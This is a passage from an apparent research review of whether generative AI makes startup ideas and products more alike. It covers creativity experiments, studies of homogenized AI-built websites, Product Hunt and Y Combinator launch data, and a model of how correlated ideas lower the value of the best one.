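The two groups started at the same level, and GPT-4 made its users' answers more alike in both tasks. Their product proposals also shared three to four times as much identical text as those of the students who worked alone. Most of the gap closed after the users lost access to GPT-4, but on day 30 their lists of uses were still more alike by 0.06, a little under half the gap while they were using it.

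The data support a more modest conclusion than the lasting narrowing of people's thinking that Liu and colleagues infer. The day-30 gap is twice the day-7 gap, whereas a habit picked up from the chatbot would be expected to fade. The sponge was also a new object, so nobody knows whether the groups would have differed on it before the experiment. The reported p-value of 0.001 or less may also overstate the certainty, because each student's idea appears in many pairs and a test that treats every pair as a separate observation counts the same ideas repeatedly. For the product task, the one that resembles a founder's work, only 0.02 of the gap remained a day after the students lost GPT-4.

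De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of a similar "rub-off" effect in the studies that tested people on new tasks after AI use. They call the evidence preliminary because it comes from few studies. If the effect is real, a founder who brainstormed with a chatbot last month might still think along its lines when working without it. The effect would also make AI users harder to distinguish from non-users in market data, since some of the convergence would come from people who had stopped using AI.

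In the same experiment, each student listed uses for an object and then picked the idea they thought was their most creative. Liu and colleagues compared these picks with the raters' favourites. Students with GPT-4 had better ideas to choose from but were generally no better at recognising the best one. Similarly, Doshi and Hauser's writers with access to AI did not rate their own stories any higher than the other writers rated theirs, although readers saw a difference. A founder who can't tell which of ten suggestions is best may take the first or ask the chatbot to choose. Either habit would make founders' ideas more alike, because they would be relying on the model to select ideas as well as to generate them.

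### How far the participants resemble founders

Apart from the contest, none of these studies chose people because they were starting or running a business. Participants were research panel members, students, and volunteers who answered adverts. Their situation differs from a founder's in ways that could lead these studies to overstate or understate the effect on founders.

The most obvious difference between founders and the participants in these experiments is that founders have money at stake. Doshi and Hauser offered no reward for a good story, and Anderson and colleagues gave each participant a $17.50 gift card for an hour's session. People with nothing at stake have little reason to reject an adequate suggestion, whereas a founder who copies a common idea may spend a year's savings on it. The incentives experiments described earlier also found that rewards can change how people use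 a model. But higher stakes can also push founders toward common ideas, because a founder with savings to lose may prefer the suggestion that sounds most likely to sell, which tends to be the familiar one.

Knowledge of a trade probably does more than money to keep founders' ideas distinct. In Doshi and Hauser's study of story writing, the most creative writers gained almost nothing from AI ideas, and people who gain little from a suggestion have less reason to adopt it. An electrician with ten years' experience can judge a chatbot's idea for a wiring tool and compare it with their own ideas. But Doshi and Hauser did not report whether the more creative writers' stories also stayed more distinct, so this remains a guess. Founders who enter a trade they don't know would lack this advantage, and cheap AI tools may well make that more common.

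The experiments gave people minutes to work on their ideas, while founders take months. During those months, customer complaints and failed prototypes give a founder information that the chatbot did not have when it made its suggestion, and the idea may change beyond recognition. But a founder may also go back to the same chatbot after each setback, which creates many more chances for the idea to move towards the chatbot's usual answers. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to find out which effect is larger.

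These experiments also used older models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If newer models give better suggestions, people would have more reason to accept them, so ideas could converge more even if the suggestions became somewhat more varied.

Experiments also differ from the economy in how many people use AI. In an experiment, everyone in the AI group has access to the model, so every pair of people in it could share a suggestion. In the Gusto survey described earlier, about 45% of new founders developed ideas with AI. If those founders are spread evenly across the economy, only about 20% of pairs consist of two AI users (0.45 × 0.45). If AI makes the ideas of two users more alike and leaves every other pair unchanged, average similarity would rise only a fifth as much among all founders as among users. The fraction may be even lower, because the 45% includes founders who used AI to develop an idea they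 already had.

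## When the same tool also builds the product

Founders with different ideas can launch products that look alike, because many now use AI to build the product too. Suppose one founder grooms dogs and another prepares tax returns for freelancers. Both ask the same AI website builder for "a modern, friendly site for my business". Neither specifies a layout, colours or a typeface, so the tool chooses them for both sites.

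### How a building tool fills the gaps

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, traced this process by reviewing 63 articles, blog posts and forum discussions and by trying six tools, including Lovable, v0 and Replit. The model's code must contain a layout, colours and content, even when the user's description is vague. The platform displays the finished page, and the user asks for changes until satisfied. Of the six tools, only Replit asked for more detail when the first request was too short.

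Defaults come partly from the model's training. According to Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), a model that gets no guidance will almost always build a landing page with the Inter typeface and purple gradients on a white background. Anthropic attributes this to the web pages that models learn from, which are dominated by safe choices that suit any site and offend nobody. The platform can add other defaults, such as templates, colour themes and ready-made buttons and menus. Two founders using the same platform could therefore share a template even if they used different models.

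A request that seems detailed can still leave many design choices open. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) examines a prompt for a screen where a clinic administrator assigns each staff member a role. The prompt fixed the navigation, colours and components, but the researchers still listed 51 reasonable ways to structure the screen. They had an AI model judge how conventional each choice was. If those judgments reflect how often designers make each choice, two independent designers would pick the same structure only 3% of the time. If a tool produced one particular structure half the time, two of its users would get the same structure at least 25% of the time.

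Specific instructions can replace some of a model's defaults. Anthropic reports that its model Claude produced better pages when users told it to avoid common typefaces, but then tended to use another popular one, Space Grotesk. The company also published a list of recommended typefaces to paste into a prompt, and founders who all paste it may end up with the same ones. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes a method that first samples a set of design attributes, then has the model build a page to match. For every model tested, these pages varied more in look and structure than pages from a plain prompt.

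### Seventy-three businesses and about a dozen designs

The most detailed evidence on what such a tool produces comes from a graduate course at the University of Washington. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux (who also led the circular-economy contest study), Zhao and Cho analysed 73 homepages that students had built, each for a different real business, including taco trucks, a veterinary clinic and an industrial contractor. The instructor strongly recommended Lovable but allowed other tools. Two of the 15 grading points rewarded both "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics" and how well the site represented the business.

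The researchers converted a screenshot of each full homepage into an embedding and multiplied the cosine similarities by 100. The average pair scored 23, and the typical site scored 49 against its closest match. Fourteen of the 73 sites had a match above 70. The most similar pair, at 86, were the sites of two IT consultancies. Different students built them, but both had the same dark opening banner, gradient accents and pattern of sections.

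Clustering software, which groups similar items, put 64 of the 73 sites (88%) into six styles. The largest style, with 21 sites, had a wide banner above a grid of identical cards and covered two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app. The count of six is tentative, because the software found from three to twelve clusters when the researchers tried 60 combinations of settings.

Boussioux, Zhao and Cho also calculated the effective number of designs. The order-2 Vendi score, which does not require clustering, gave 12.0, and two calculations based on the six clusters gave 8.0 and 6.0. By a similar calculation, the students' businesses amounted to 21.6 effective types. They conclude that 73 separate design problems yielded roughly a dozen designs.

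That makes the sites sound more like copies than they were. If every pair had scored 22.8, with no close matches, the Vendi score would still have been only about 15. Most of the fall from 73 to 12 therefore comes from a moderate resemblance among all the pages, which any set of small-business homepages might have. The comparison with 21.6 is also loose, because designs can be partly alike, but business types either match or don't.

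Much of the resemblance was in the lower parts of the page. When the researchers compared only the opening screens, the average pair scored 11 and the effective number of designs rose to 24. Students may have put most of their effort into what a visitor sees first. Fonts and colours also varied little. Of the 72 sites whose fonts the researchers could read, 24 used Playfair Display, a typeface on Anthropic's list, for headings, and half used Inter for body text. Among the 54 sites with a vivid accent colour, 28 used a warm or earthy one and 11 used blue.

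The type of business explained only about a fifth of the uncertainty about a site's style. Technology firms tended to get less distinctive sites than shops and creative businesses, which would matter to software founders, but the differences between sectors could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

### Between the intention and the finished page

To see how defaults persist, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho analysed nine screen recordings, about eight hours long in total, in which students thought aloud as they built. For eight prompts, they could compare what the student typed with what the student had said in the previous four minutes. The students voiced 38 intentions and typed 27 of them. The 11 they left out included a wish to avoid AI-generated images. Some omissions may have been deliberate, but the tool still had to fill each gap.

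People also asked for less as sessions went on. Every opening prompt was a request to build something, compared with 11% of later prompts. Another 56% of the later prompts requested only adjustments, such as making the page more modern or inviting. Many people want a modern and inviting page, so such requests probably push different sites in the same direction, much as the instruction to make ideas bolder did with product ideas. These percentages come from only 25 prompts.

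Students rarely checked for originality aloud. Of the 440 judgements they voiced about the tool's output, 185 concerned whether something worked, 154 how it looked, 64 whether it suited the business, and 15 (3.4%) originality. After 14 of the 54 prompts, they voiced no judgement at all. A student might notice that a page looks generic without saying so. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and people had not finished checking it. Nine sessions were too few to test whether students who specified more ended up with more distinctive sites. The recordings show how defaults could survive, but they don't show that this process caused the similarity.

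A survey gives some idea of whether students could tell how distinctive their sites were. Fifty-seven rated how far they, rather than the AI, had led the work, averaging 67 out of 100. The 58 who answered the other questions were very satisfied with the AI (6.4 out of 7) and rated their own sites highly (6.1 out of 7). These ratings had little or no correlation with how distinctive a site was (0.06 for control, 0.00 for satisfaction and 0.13 for quality). The sample is large enough to make a strong link unlikely, but a weak one is possible. The survey did not ask students how original they thought their site was, so it can't show that they misjudged it.

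The result more likely came from each student seeing only one site than from indifference. Whether a site is distinctive depends on what the others look like, and 48 of the 78 students with usable written reflections discussed originality or the generic look of AI output. In 65 accounts of showing a site to owners and customers, people asked for accurate opening hours, working links and easier navigation, but nobody asked for the site to look less like other sites. A founder who tests a page on customers one at a time may get the same kind of feedback.

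### Whether people would have done any better without AI

No group built sites without AI. The students also attended the same lectures, saw the same examples and worked to the same grading criteria, and some appear to have pasted text from the assignment into their prompts. Any of these could have made their sites more alike, and so could the subject, because small businesses need similar things from a homepage.

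Websites were already growing more alike before generative AI. *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (Goree, Crandall and colleagues, 2021) compared archived homepages from 2003 to 2019. Among 100 large American companies, designs became more varied until 2007 and more similar afterwards, and the average distance between page layouts fell by 44% between 2010 and 2019. Layouts also converged among popular websites and among websites nominated for the Webby Awards. Colours converged only among the company sites.

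The cause appears to have been shared tools that predate generative AI. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, sites had to work on small screens, and developers increasingly relied on free libraries of ready-made code. Pairs of sites that both used Bootstrap, a popular library from Twitter, had more similar layouts than other pairs. But pairs that shared React, another library, had slightly less similar layouts, though there were only 36 such pairs. In interviews, 11 experienced web designers also said that libraries, templates and mobile phones had shaped their work.

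This history makes it harder to blame AI for the similarity among the students' sites, because people using ordinary templates might have produced pages just as alike. The AI defaults may have come from the same trend, since the models learned from a web that had already converged. Shin and colleagues argue that AI could still increase the convergence. Human designers often adjust a library's standard look, whereas someone who can't read the code is more likely to accept it unchanged. That prediction is reasonable, but they did not measure the effect.

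Unlike the Lovable study, the study by Rusia and colleagues compares AI models with human designers. The researchers gave the designers and 15 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same briefs for 80 kinds of page. Each kind had two briefs with the same goal but a different product and content. They scored the difference between two pages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pages compared | Average difference |
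|---|---|
| One model, same goal, two different products | 0.581 |
| Human designers, same goal, two different products | 0.902 |
| One model, two unrelated tasks | 0.811 |
| Two companies' models, identical brief | 0.592 |
| A human designer and a model, identical brief | 0.764 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to founders with different ideas. A model's designs varied much less from product to product than the human designs did. The more varied human designs were still functional, meeting 98.0% of the requirements in the briefs, within the models' range of 93.4% to 99.2%.

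The gap might be smaller in practice. The human designers adapted published examples from online galleries, which gave them a varied starting point, while each model received one prompt with no request for originality and no revisions. The two human pages in a pair may also have come from different designers. This is a fair comparison for founders, because two founders who each hire a designer would usually hire different people. Rusia and colleagues did not measure how much human designers differ when given the same brief. They work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools.

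Switching models would not necessarily help. GPT-6 Astra's pages differed most from those of other companies' models (0.646) but changed least from one product to another (0.472). A founder who chose it to stand out would get a page that looked different from those made with other models, but much like those of its other users. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026, *Design Theater*) gave 24 tasks to five building tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, v0 and Bolt) and report that the tools converged in appearance and layout but varied more in colour. The distances between pairs of tools fell in a narrow range, from 0.119 to 0.151 for appearance. This shows that the tools were about equally far apart, but without human designs for comparison, it does not show that they were close.

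### The design and the business idea

The students' study can't show whether AI makes business ideas converge, because the students chose existing businesses before they opened the tool. Its similarity scores compare screenshots, not what each business sells. A barber and an IT firm can have the same grid of cards on their sites without competing for customers or copying each other's idea. The older history also suggests that sites can look more alike while their content becomes less alike. Goree and colleagues found that the code specific to each company's site, including its content, became less similar over the years in which layouts converged.

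Design and idea are harder to separate when the product is software. A restaurant's website advertises its product, but the steps a customer goes through in a booking app are a large part of the product. If two founders with different customers in mind both leave those steps to the tool, they may get apps that work in much the same way and have the same faults. Imteyaz and colleagues set tasks that implied certain needs without stating them, such as helping users recover from errors. Four of the five tools met 6% or fewer of the implied needs that concerned how a page behaves. A founder who knows that customers often mistype a date can ask for a way to correct it, but founders who use the same tools and don't think of this will probably launch without it.

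This kind of convergence would be easy to miss in data on product launches. Two apps for different customers can have different tags and descriptions but share almost every screen, and two apps that do the same job can look nothing alike.

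## What happened on Product Hunt after ChatGPT

Besides running experiments with students and research panels, researchers can compare the products that thousands of makers launched before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Much of this work uses one website, Product Hunt. One study found that launches there became more distinctive after ChatGPT, while another found that they became less distinctive.

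### What the site records

Product Hunt is an American website, founded in 2013, where people present new apps, web services and other digital products. Makers post a description, screenshots and a link, and the page names the people who worked on the product. Visitors try the product, comment and vote. The site ranks each day's launches by a score based on votes, comments and other activity. By the end of July 2025, makers had launched more than 315,000 products on the site, according to Kim and colleagues. Cao (2019), in *Information Frictions in New Venture Finance*, found that a drop in rank for reasons unrelated to the product reduced early-stage fundraising by 9.5% relative to the average.

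Researchers use Product Hunt because it shows ideas early. Company registers and databases of venture capital deals mostly contain firms that lasted long enough to incorporate or raise money. A study using them would miss a founder who launched a near-copy of another product and gave up within a month. Product Hunt also gives each product's launch date and number of makers, and its votes are a rough early measure of what users think.

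Product Hunt covers digital products, so it offers no evidence about restaurants, clinics or kitchen gadgets, and not every launch is a new venture. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025), a different paper from the vibe coding study described earlier, includes only new ventures whose founders could be traced. It excludes posts without a named maker, podcasts, books, games, ventures with more than 30 launch posts, and web addresses more than six years old. It also excludes founders who had no work history on LinkedIn or lived outside North America, Europe and Asia. This left 59,642 launches from January 2020 to June 2025. Kim and colleagues, who applied looser rules to nearly the same period, counted 160,143. Their figure probably includes many side projects, which AI tools make much easier to build.

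### More launches, mostly by people working alone

Kim and colleagues counted 29,326 launches in 2022 and 41,169 in 2023, a rise of 40%, and by 2025 launches were approaching twice their level before ChatGPT. But growth had begun earlier. Their monthly averages imply about 1,300 launches a month from April 2020 to the end of 2021 and about 2,400 a month in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until 30 November 2022. Anyone who simply compares the years before and after its release would therefore attribute to ChatGPT some growth that was already under way.

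To get around this, Kim and colleagues compared people who launched alone with teams of two or more. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. For founder type g (solo or team) in month t, the regression is:

outcome(g, t) = β × Post(t) × Solo(g) + month effect(t) + type effect(g) + error

Post is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before. Solo is 1 for people who launched alone and 0 for teams. The month effects control for anything that changed equally for both types, such as a general boom in software, and the type effects control for lasting differences between solo founders and teams. β is then the change for solo founders minus the change for teams.

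When the outcome is the logarithm of monthly launches, β is 0.264, which means solo launches grew about 30% more than team launches. The gap widened each year. Compared with 2022, solo launches had grown about 10% more than team launches by 2023, 23% more by 2024 and 86% more by 2025.

The method assumes that solo and team launches would have followed parallel paths without ChatGPT. The data for 2019 and 2020 fit that assumption, but 2021 doesn't. Solo launches gained about as much on team launches between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, as they did in 2023. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to three unusual months in 2021. Without those months, the earlier gain shrinks by about a third and is no longer statistically significant. The 2023 gain is still weak evidence of an effect from ChatGPT, because it is no larger than a change that happened without it. The jump in 2025 is far too big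 to dismiss for that reason, and it fits the spread of tools that build whole products. Cao and Bhatia counted products that still used the web address of a website builder such as Replit or Framer. The number tripled in late 2022, levelled off and then rose steeply from early 2024.

Solo founders' share rose most in categories where teams used to dominate, such as financial technology and business software. The regression behind this result somewhat exaggerates the pattern because it compares each category's change with its starting point. If a category's early solo share was unusually low partly by chance, it would tend to rise afterwards anyway.

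Few of the new products had a second launch. Kim and colleagues call a product one-shot if its makers post no update on the site within 12 months. Among solo founders, the one-shot share rose from 95.1% to 97%, more than twice the rise for teams. The share who posted an update therefore fell by about two-fifths, from 4.9% to 3%. Makers can improve a product without announcing it on Product Hunt, so the one-shot share overstates how many gave up. But one would expect it to rise if more people were testing ideas cheaply and moving on.

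Teams still did best in the rankings. Their share of each day's top ten products rose from 50% to 53%, and their share of the top thirty from 38% to 40%, although the second rise could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The gains in the top ten went mostly to teams of four or more. Some of these gains could be due to the increase in launches, from roughly 55 a day to 110. This made a place in the top ten harder to win, and teams already had a larger share of the higher ranks.

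Kim and colleagues write that teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points, but their table shows a fall of 15 points, from 34% to 19%. The table includes only 22,405 launches from before ChatGPT, although their monthly averages imply about 53,000. Of these 22,405, 99% ranked in a day's top fifty, so the table seems to leave out most of the low-ranked launches from that period, which were more often by solo founders. In the monthly averages, teams made 21% of launches before ChatGPT, so the two-point fall is more believable.

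### A small rise in the rarity of tags

Kim and colleagues then ran the same regression with the average rarity of products' tag combinations as the outcome. Rarity rose for both solo founders and teams, but it rose more for solo founders. The estimate of this extra rise, β, was 0.036 (standard error 0.004), which Kim and colleagues describe as about 4%.

The effect is small but precisely estimated. Tag rarity is a logarithm, so a gap of 0.036 means that the typical number of products sharing a solo founder's tags fell by about 3.5% relative to the number sharing a team's tags. A gap of that size would arise if one solo launch in 19 went from sharing its tag combination with one other product to having it alone. Kim and colleagues also reassigned the solo and team labels at random and concluded that chance was unlikely to explain the result.

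β cannot show whether launches as a whole became more distinctive. Suppose the average rarity for teams fell from −0.50 to −0.60, and for solo founders from −0.60 to −0.664. Both would have become less distinctive, yet β would still be 0.036, because the solo founders fell by less. The evidence for a general rise is the separate before-and-after comparison, which has no control group.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the gains in distinctiveness "fade away gradually", but their yearly estimates do not show this for the gap between solo founders and teams, which was 0.028 in 2023 and 0.037 in both 2024 and 2025. Distinctiveness could still have fallen back for both groups at once, since the month effects would hide such a decline, but the paper does not estimate one. Kim and colleagues also suggest that similar tools and shared inputs may eventually draw founders toward similar products,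 citing Doshi and Hauser's story experiment and Jiang and colleagues' tests of language models, not evidence from Product Hunt.

### A fall in the share of distinctive launches

*Does generative AI make startup ideas alike?* (2026), by Cheng and Gao, reaches the opposite conclusion. According to a summary by Lu and colleagues, Cheng and Gao analysed 291,314 launches and found that startup ideas became more similar after ChatGPT's release. The share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%, and the fall was concentrated in categories where AI could more easily help people come up with ideas. The summary does not give the measure of similarity, the comparison group or the dates, so any explanation of why the result differs from Kim and colleagues' is provisional.

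The difference between categories is evidence against explanations that apply to the whole site. If founders everywhere had become less imaginative, or the site had changed its rules for everyone, the fall should have been about as large in categories where AI is little help with ideas.

Although distinctive launches made up a smaller share of the total after ChatGPT, their number may have risen. Kim and colleagues' counts imply about 1,660 launches a month before ChatGPT and 3,340 after it. If Cheng and Gao's percentages applied to those launches, the number of distinctive ones would have risen from about 420 a month to about 530. This estimate is rough because it combines totals from one study with shares from another, but it shows that the typical launch could have become less distinctive while the site gained more distinctive products each month.

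### How both results can hold

The two teams may have measured different things. If Cheng and Gao compared descriptions, as their conclusion about similar ideas suggests, the two AI assistants in the earlier example (one for meeting notes, one for lecture notes) would have counted as nearly identical despite their different tags. Founders who offered the same kind of AI product to many different customers would therefore raise tag rarity while making descriptions more alike.

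The comparison group also matters. Kim and colleagues' same-day comparison would miss a near-identical product launched the day before. Comparing launches over a longer period would catch it, but later launches would then have more predecessors to resemble.

An analysis of a different group of startups shows how large that problem can be. Funding Watcher's *YC batches got twice as likely to repeat an earlier YC company* (2026) compared 6,142 companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor that funds startups in batches several times a year. A company had a match if its description had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with an earlier company's. In the Summer 2025 batch, 89.1% of companies had a match among all 5,184 predecessors, but only 46.5% had one among a random 500. In the Summer 2013 batch, which had about 500 predecessors, the figure was 23.5% either way. The rise from 2013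 to 2025 was therefore 66 percentage points when the comparison group grew and 23 when it stayed a fixed size.

If Cheng and Gao compared each launch with everything before it, some of the fall they found, from 25% to 16%, could have the same cause. The site's growth would not explain the rise in tag rarity that Kim and colleagues found, since more launches a day should lower it.

Kim and colleagues reported an average and Cheng and Gao reported a share, and these two measures can also move in opposite directions on identical data. Suppose that on one day before ChatGPT, 25 of 100 launches have a unique combination of tags, and the other 75 form groups of five with the same tags. The average rarity is −1.21. On a later day, 16 launches have a unique combination, and the other 84 form groups of three. The average rarity has risen to −0.92 because the groups are smaller, but the share of unique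 products has fallen from 25% to 16%.

Cheng and Gao's sample also has 131,000 more launches than Kim and colleagues', which suggests that it covers more years, more kinds of post, or both. An earlier starting point would change the pre-ChatGPT baseline. Product Hunt was smaller in its first years and closer to its Silicon Valley origins, so a comparison with 2015 could give a different answer from a comparison with 2021.

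Calculating both measures on the same launches would be the simplest way to find out which of these differences matters. If description similarity and tag rarity both rose across the 160,143 launches that Kim and colleagues used, the two studies' findings would be consistent, and the studies would differ only in what they measured.

### Whether AI supplied the ideas

Neither result shows that founders took their ideas from a chatbot. In Kim and colleagues' study, solo founders and teams both got ChatGPT on the same day, so teams are not an untreated control group. If ChatGPT had changed the distinctiveness of solo founders' and teams' products by the same amount, β would be zero. A positive β could mean that AI helped solo founders find unusual combinations, or that teams moved into crowded categories while solo founders carried on as before.

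Several other changes happened on Product Hunt at about the same time, and each could have moved one measure or both.

ChatGPT gave entrepreneurs a new technology to build on as well as a source of suggestions. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) used AI tools to classify American startups by what they sell, based on company profiles and websites. They call a firm AI-native if its product or service depends on generative AI. Of the startups whose websites had enough information to classify them, 15.6% were AI-native, compared with 42.8% of those founded in 2023 or later.

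A growing share of AI products could make launches more alike even if every founder came up with the idea without AI. Suppose AI products rose from 5% of launches to 43%, and the average similarity score was 0.20 higher for pairs of AI products than for other pairs. The chance that two random launches are both AI products would rise from 0.25% to about 18%, and average similarity would rise by 0.036. AI products may also resemble each other because they run on the same few models. Bena and colleagues judged that 44% of AI-native startups relied heavily on outside AI models and another 51% relied on them meaningfully. Only 1.3% built core models or infrastructure.

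Founders have crowded into promising fields even without using chatbots. *Marginal ideas* (Sariri and Horton, 2026), a study of 37,818 American startups in 2,045 niches, describes founders who enter attractive niches without considering the customers they take from one another. A widely publicized new technology gives these founders an obvious field to enter at the same time.

The Y Combinator companies are consistent with this. In the Spring 2026 batch, 46 of 195 companies formed a single chain of AI agent and automation startups, in which each company closely matched at least one other. The share of companies with a match among 500 earlier ones averaged 18.3% in the batches from 2013 to 2019 and reached 27.4% in Summer 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It later rose to 46.5%, then fell to 34.7% in the Summer 2026 batch. About a third of the rise to 46.5% therefore came too early for ChatGPT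 to have caused it. But the rise may have started later than it appears, because Funding Watcher described each company from its current website, and a company from 2021 that has since switched to AI would look like a recent one. Y Combinator also chooses whom to fund, so its batches reflect its taste as well as founders' ideas.

AI coding tools have brought in founders who would not have launched a product before. Cao and Bhatia estimated this effect by comparing 42 Product Hunt categories where founders used AI website builders heavily with 43 where they used them less. After the third quarter of 2022, when AI coding assistants began to spread, the heavy-use categories had 42% more first-time launches than expected from the comparison, and their typical time to launch fell further. The effect was twice as large for founders without management experience or a business degree as for those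 who had them.

Cao and Bhatia inferred heavy use from the share of a category's launches that stayed on the web address of a builder such as Replit, rather than from records of what individual founders used. They counted launches from 2021 to mid-2025. Most of that period falls after the change they were studying, so the heavy-use group could include categories that attracted many quick projects for some other reason. They also date the change to several months before ChatGPT. The tools spreading at that time wrote code, so a rise in launches then is weak evidence about where the ideas came from.

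Bena and colleagues found that the number of new firms also rose well beyond Product Hunt. They ranked industries by how often people used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the tasks done by workers in each industry. After generative AI spread, the number of new firms rose over 20% more in the more exposed half than in the other half. Monthly applications to register a business rose only 3.8% more, but those figures are grouped into about twenty broad sectors, which mix exposed industries with others. Bena and colleagues report that founders in exposed industries came from companies that were hiring, and did not seem to take a pay cut when they left. This is evidence against the explanation that technology workers started firms because they had lost their jobs and had no choice.

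Newcomers could account for the whole fall that Cheng and Gao found in the share of distinctive launches, from 25% to 16%. Suppose launches doubled, and 25% of launches by founders who would have launched anyway were still distinctive. If 7% of the newcomers' launches were distinctive, the overall share would be 16%, even though no founder had changed their idea. Newcomers could also raise the share, because they may know markets that earlier founders didn't. Bena and colleagues found that new firms in exposed industries spread to regions with little venture capital and few specialised workers. They also found that founders in these industries increasingly came from jobs in which people use AI a lot, such as programming, which could make their ideas narrower.

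Chatbot-written launch texts share a style that could have inflated Cheng and Gao's result, depending on how they processed the text, but it cannot explain a change in tags. Funding Watcher tried to remove the effect of style by having GPT-5 mini write a neutral five-sentence description of every company, covering the same points in the same order. Similarity still rose sharply in recent Y Combinator batches, so a shared writing style is probably not the main cause there. Nobody has published the same check for Product Hunt.

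**Changes in tags.** Tag combinations can become rarer without any change in the products. Suppose ten launches on one day all carry the single tag Productivity, so each scores −2.30. If five of them add an Artificial Intelligence tag, there are two groups of five and every product scores −1.61. This rise of 0.69 is about 19 times the gap that Kim and colleagues estimated between solo founders and teams, so a small difference in how often the two groups add such a tag would be enough to produce the whole gap. If all ten products later add the AI tag, they share a combination again and the score returns to −2.30. A new tag that spreads through the site could therefore produce a rise in distinctiveness that later fades, even if the ideas stay the same.

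Founders may also copy one another. Kim and colleagues note that entrepreneurs browse Product Hunt for inspiration and to watch competitors, and a visible success could draw imitators whether or not they use AI. Funding Watcher looked for something similar at Y Combinator by comparing companies with the previous batch and with 500 random earlier companies. From 2014 to mid-2024, the closest match in each group was about equally similar. Funding Watcher concluded that the previous batch had no special influence. But that batch always had fewer than 500 companies, and a smaller group offers fewer chances of a close match. The tie therefore suggests that neighbouring batches were somewhat more alike than chance would predict, perhaps because founders copied one another or faced the same market.

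Of these explanations, the rush into AI products and easier entry have the most direct evidence, since several datasets show both happening at the right time. The best evidence that AI also supplied ideas is Cheng and Gao's finding that distinctiveness fell most in categories where AI can help with ideas. But those may well also be the categories where AI makes products easiest to build and where AI products are most common. If so, any of the three explanations could produce this pattern.

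### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different combination of results, and each suggests a check that researchers could run.

| Explanation | Effect on tag rarity | Effect on similarity of descriptions | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplied the ideas | Either direction | Rises | Compare founders who got their idea from AI with founders who used it only to build |
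| Rush into AI products | Rises while only some products have an AI tag, then falls | Rises | Repeat the analysis without AI products |
| Cheaper entry | Depends on the newcomers | Depends on the newcomers | Follow makers who launched both before and after ChatGPT |
| AI-written descriptions | None | Rises | Rewrite every description in one style |
| More tags, or new ones | Rises at first | None | Label all launches again with one fixed set of tags |

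Researchers could run most of these checks on data that already exist. Product Hunt lists makers by name, so a study could follow people who launched products both before and after ChatGPT. A fall in distinctiveness among them could not come from newcomers, though such people are unusually persistent and the results might not apply to first-time founders. Launch pages keep their original text, which would avoid Funding Watcher's problem with websites that have changed since. Comparing each product with the same number of randomly chosen earlier launches would keep the site's growth from affecting the result.

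The first check requires knowing where founders got their ideas, which no launch page shows. Cao and Bhatia point out that AI tools often leave no obvious trace on a finished website, and a conversation in which a chatbot suggested an idea leaves none. Researchers would have to ask founders at launch where the idea came from, or obtain their chat histories with permission. Founders may not remember accurately, and some would be reluctant to admit that a chatbot suggested their idea.

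An experiment would avoid relying on founders' memory. A startup programme could give a random half of its applicants an AI tool that suggests ideas, give everyone the same tools for building and writing, and a year later compare how similar the products were within each half. Where random assignment isn't possible, the next best option would be to study a platform that introduces such a tool to some users before others. *When everyone gets the same spark* (Vogel, Förderer and Tucker, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to AI-assisted ideation on YouTube, where researchers can observe what creators go on to publish. A similar study of founders would need a tool that supplies ideas without also writing the code. Otherwise, the effect of easier building would again be mixed up with the effect of shared suggestions.

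## What convergence costs founders and the economy

When founders all search for ideas in the same place, they may miss an exceptional one. If they all find the same good idea, they have to share its customers. Similar products are not a loss in themselves, since buyers still benefit when fifty founders sell good desk organisers.

### Why the best idea matters more than the average one

A founder who thinks of a hundred products will usually build only one, so Terwiesch and colleagues care most about the best idea in a set. They compare ideas to financial options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to make a deal. Like an option, an idea that its owner is free to drop can never be worth less than zero.

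Suppose one list has ten ideas that would each earn $50,000. Another has nine that would earn nothing and one that would earn $200,000. The second list has a lower average ($20,000), but it is better for a founder who can spot the good idea.

Drawing on earlier work by Girotra and others, Terwiesch and colleagues list three ways to improve the best idea: generate more ideas, raise their average quality, and widen the spread of quality. AI clearly helps with the first and, judging by the purchase ratings, with the second. Convergence can narrow the spread. A hundred ideas that tend to succeed or fail together are less likely to include an exceptional one than a hundred that succeed or fail independently.

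### The best of a hundred ideas

A standard result in statistics shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and the qualities of any two ideas have the same correlation, r. Then:

expected best of N ideas = mean + standard deviation × √(1 − r) × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average value of the highest of N independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

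The factor √(1 − r) comes from splitting each idea's quality into a part that all the ideas share and a part unique to that idea. The shared part is the same whichever idea a founder picks, so picking the best one brings a benefit only from differences in the unique part, whose standard deviation is √(1 − r) times that of overall quality.

The table applies the formula to 100 ideas. The third column shows how far AI would have to raise the average, in standard deviations, to make up for the correlation.

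| Correlation (r) | Best of 100, in standard deviations above the mean | Rise in the mean needed to break even | Independent ideas with an equally good best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 0.13 | about 70 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 | 0.34 | about 41 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.74 | about 16 |

At a correlation of 0.5, AI must raise the mean quality of ideas by more than about 0.74 standard deviations for the best of 100 ideas to be better than the best of 100 independent ones. That increase would make the average AI-assisted idea better than about three-quarters of unaided ones.

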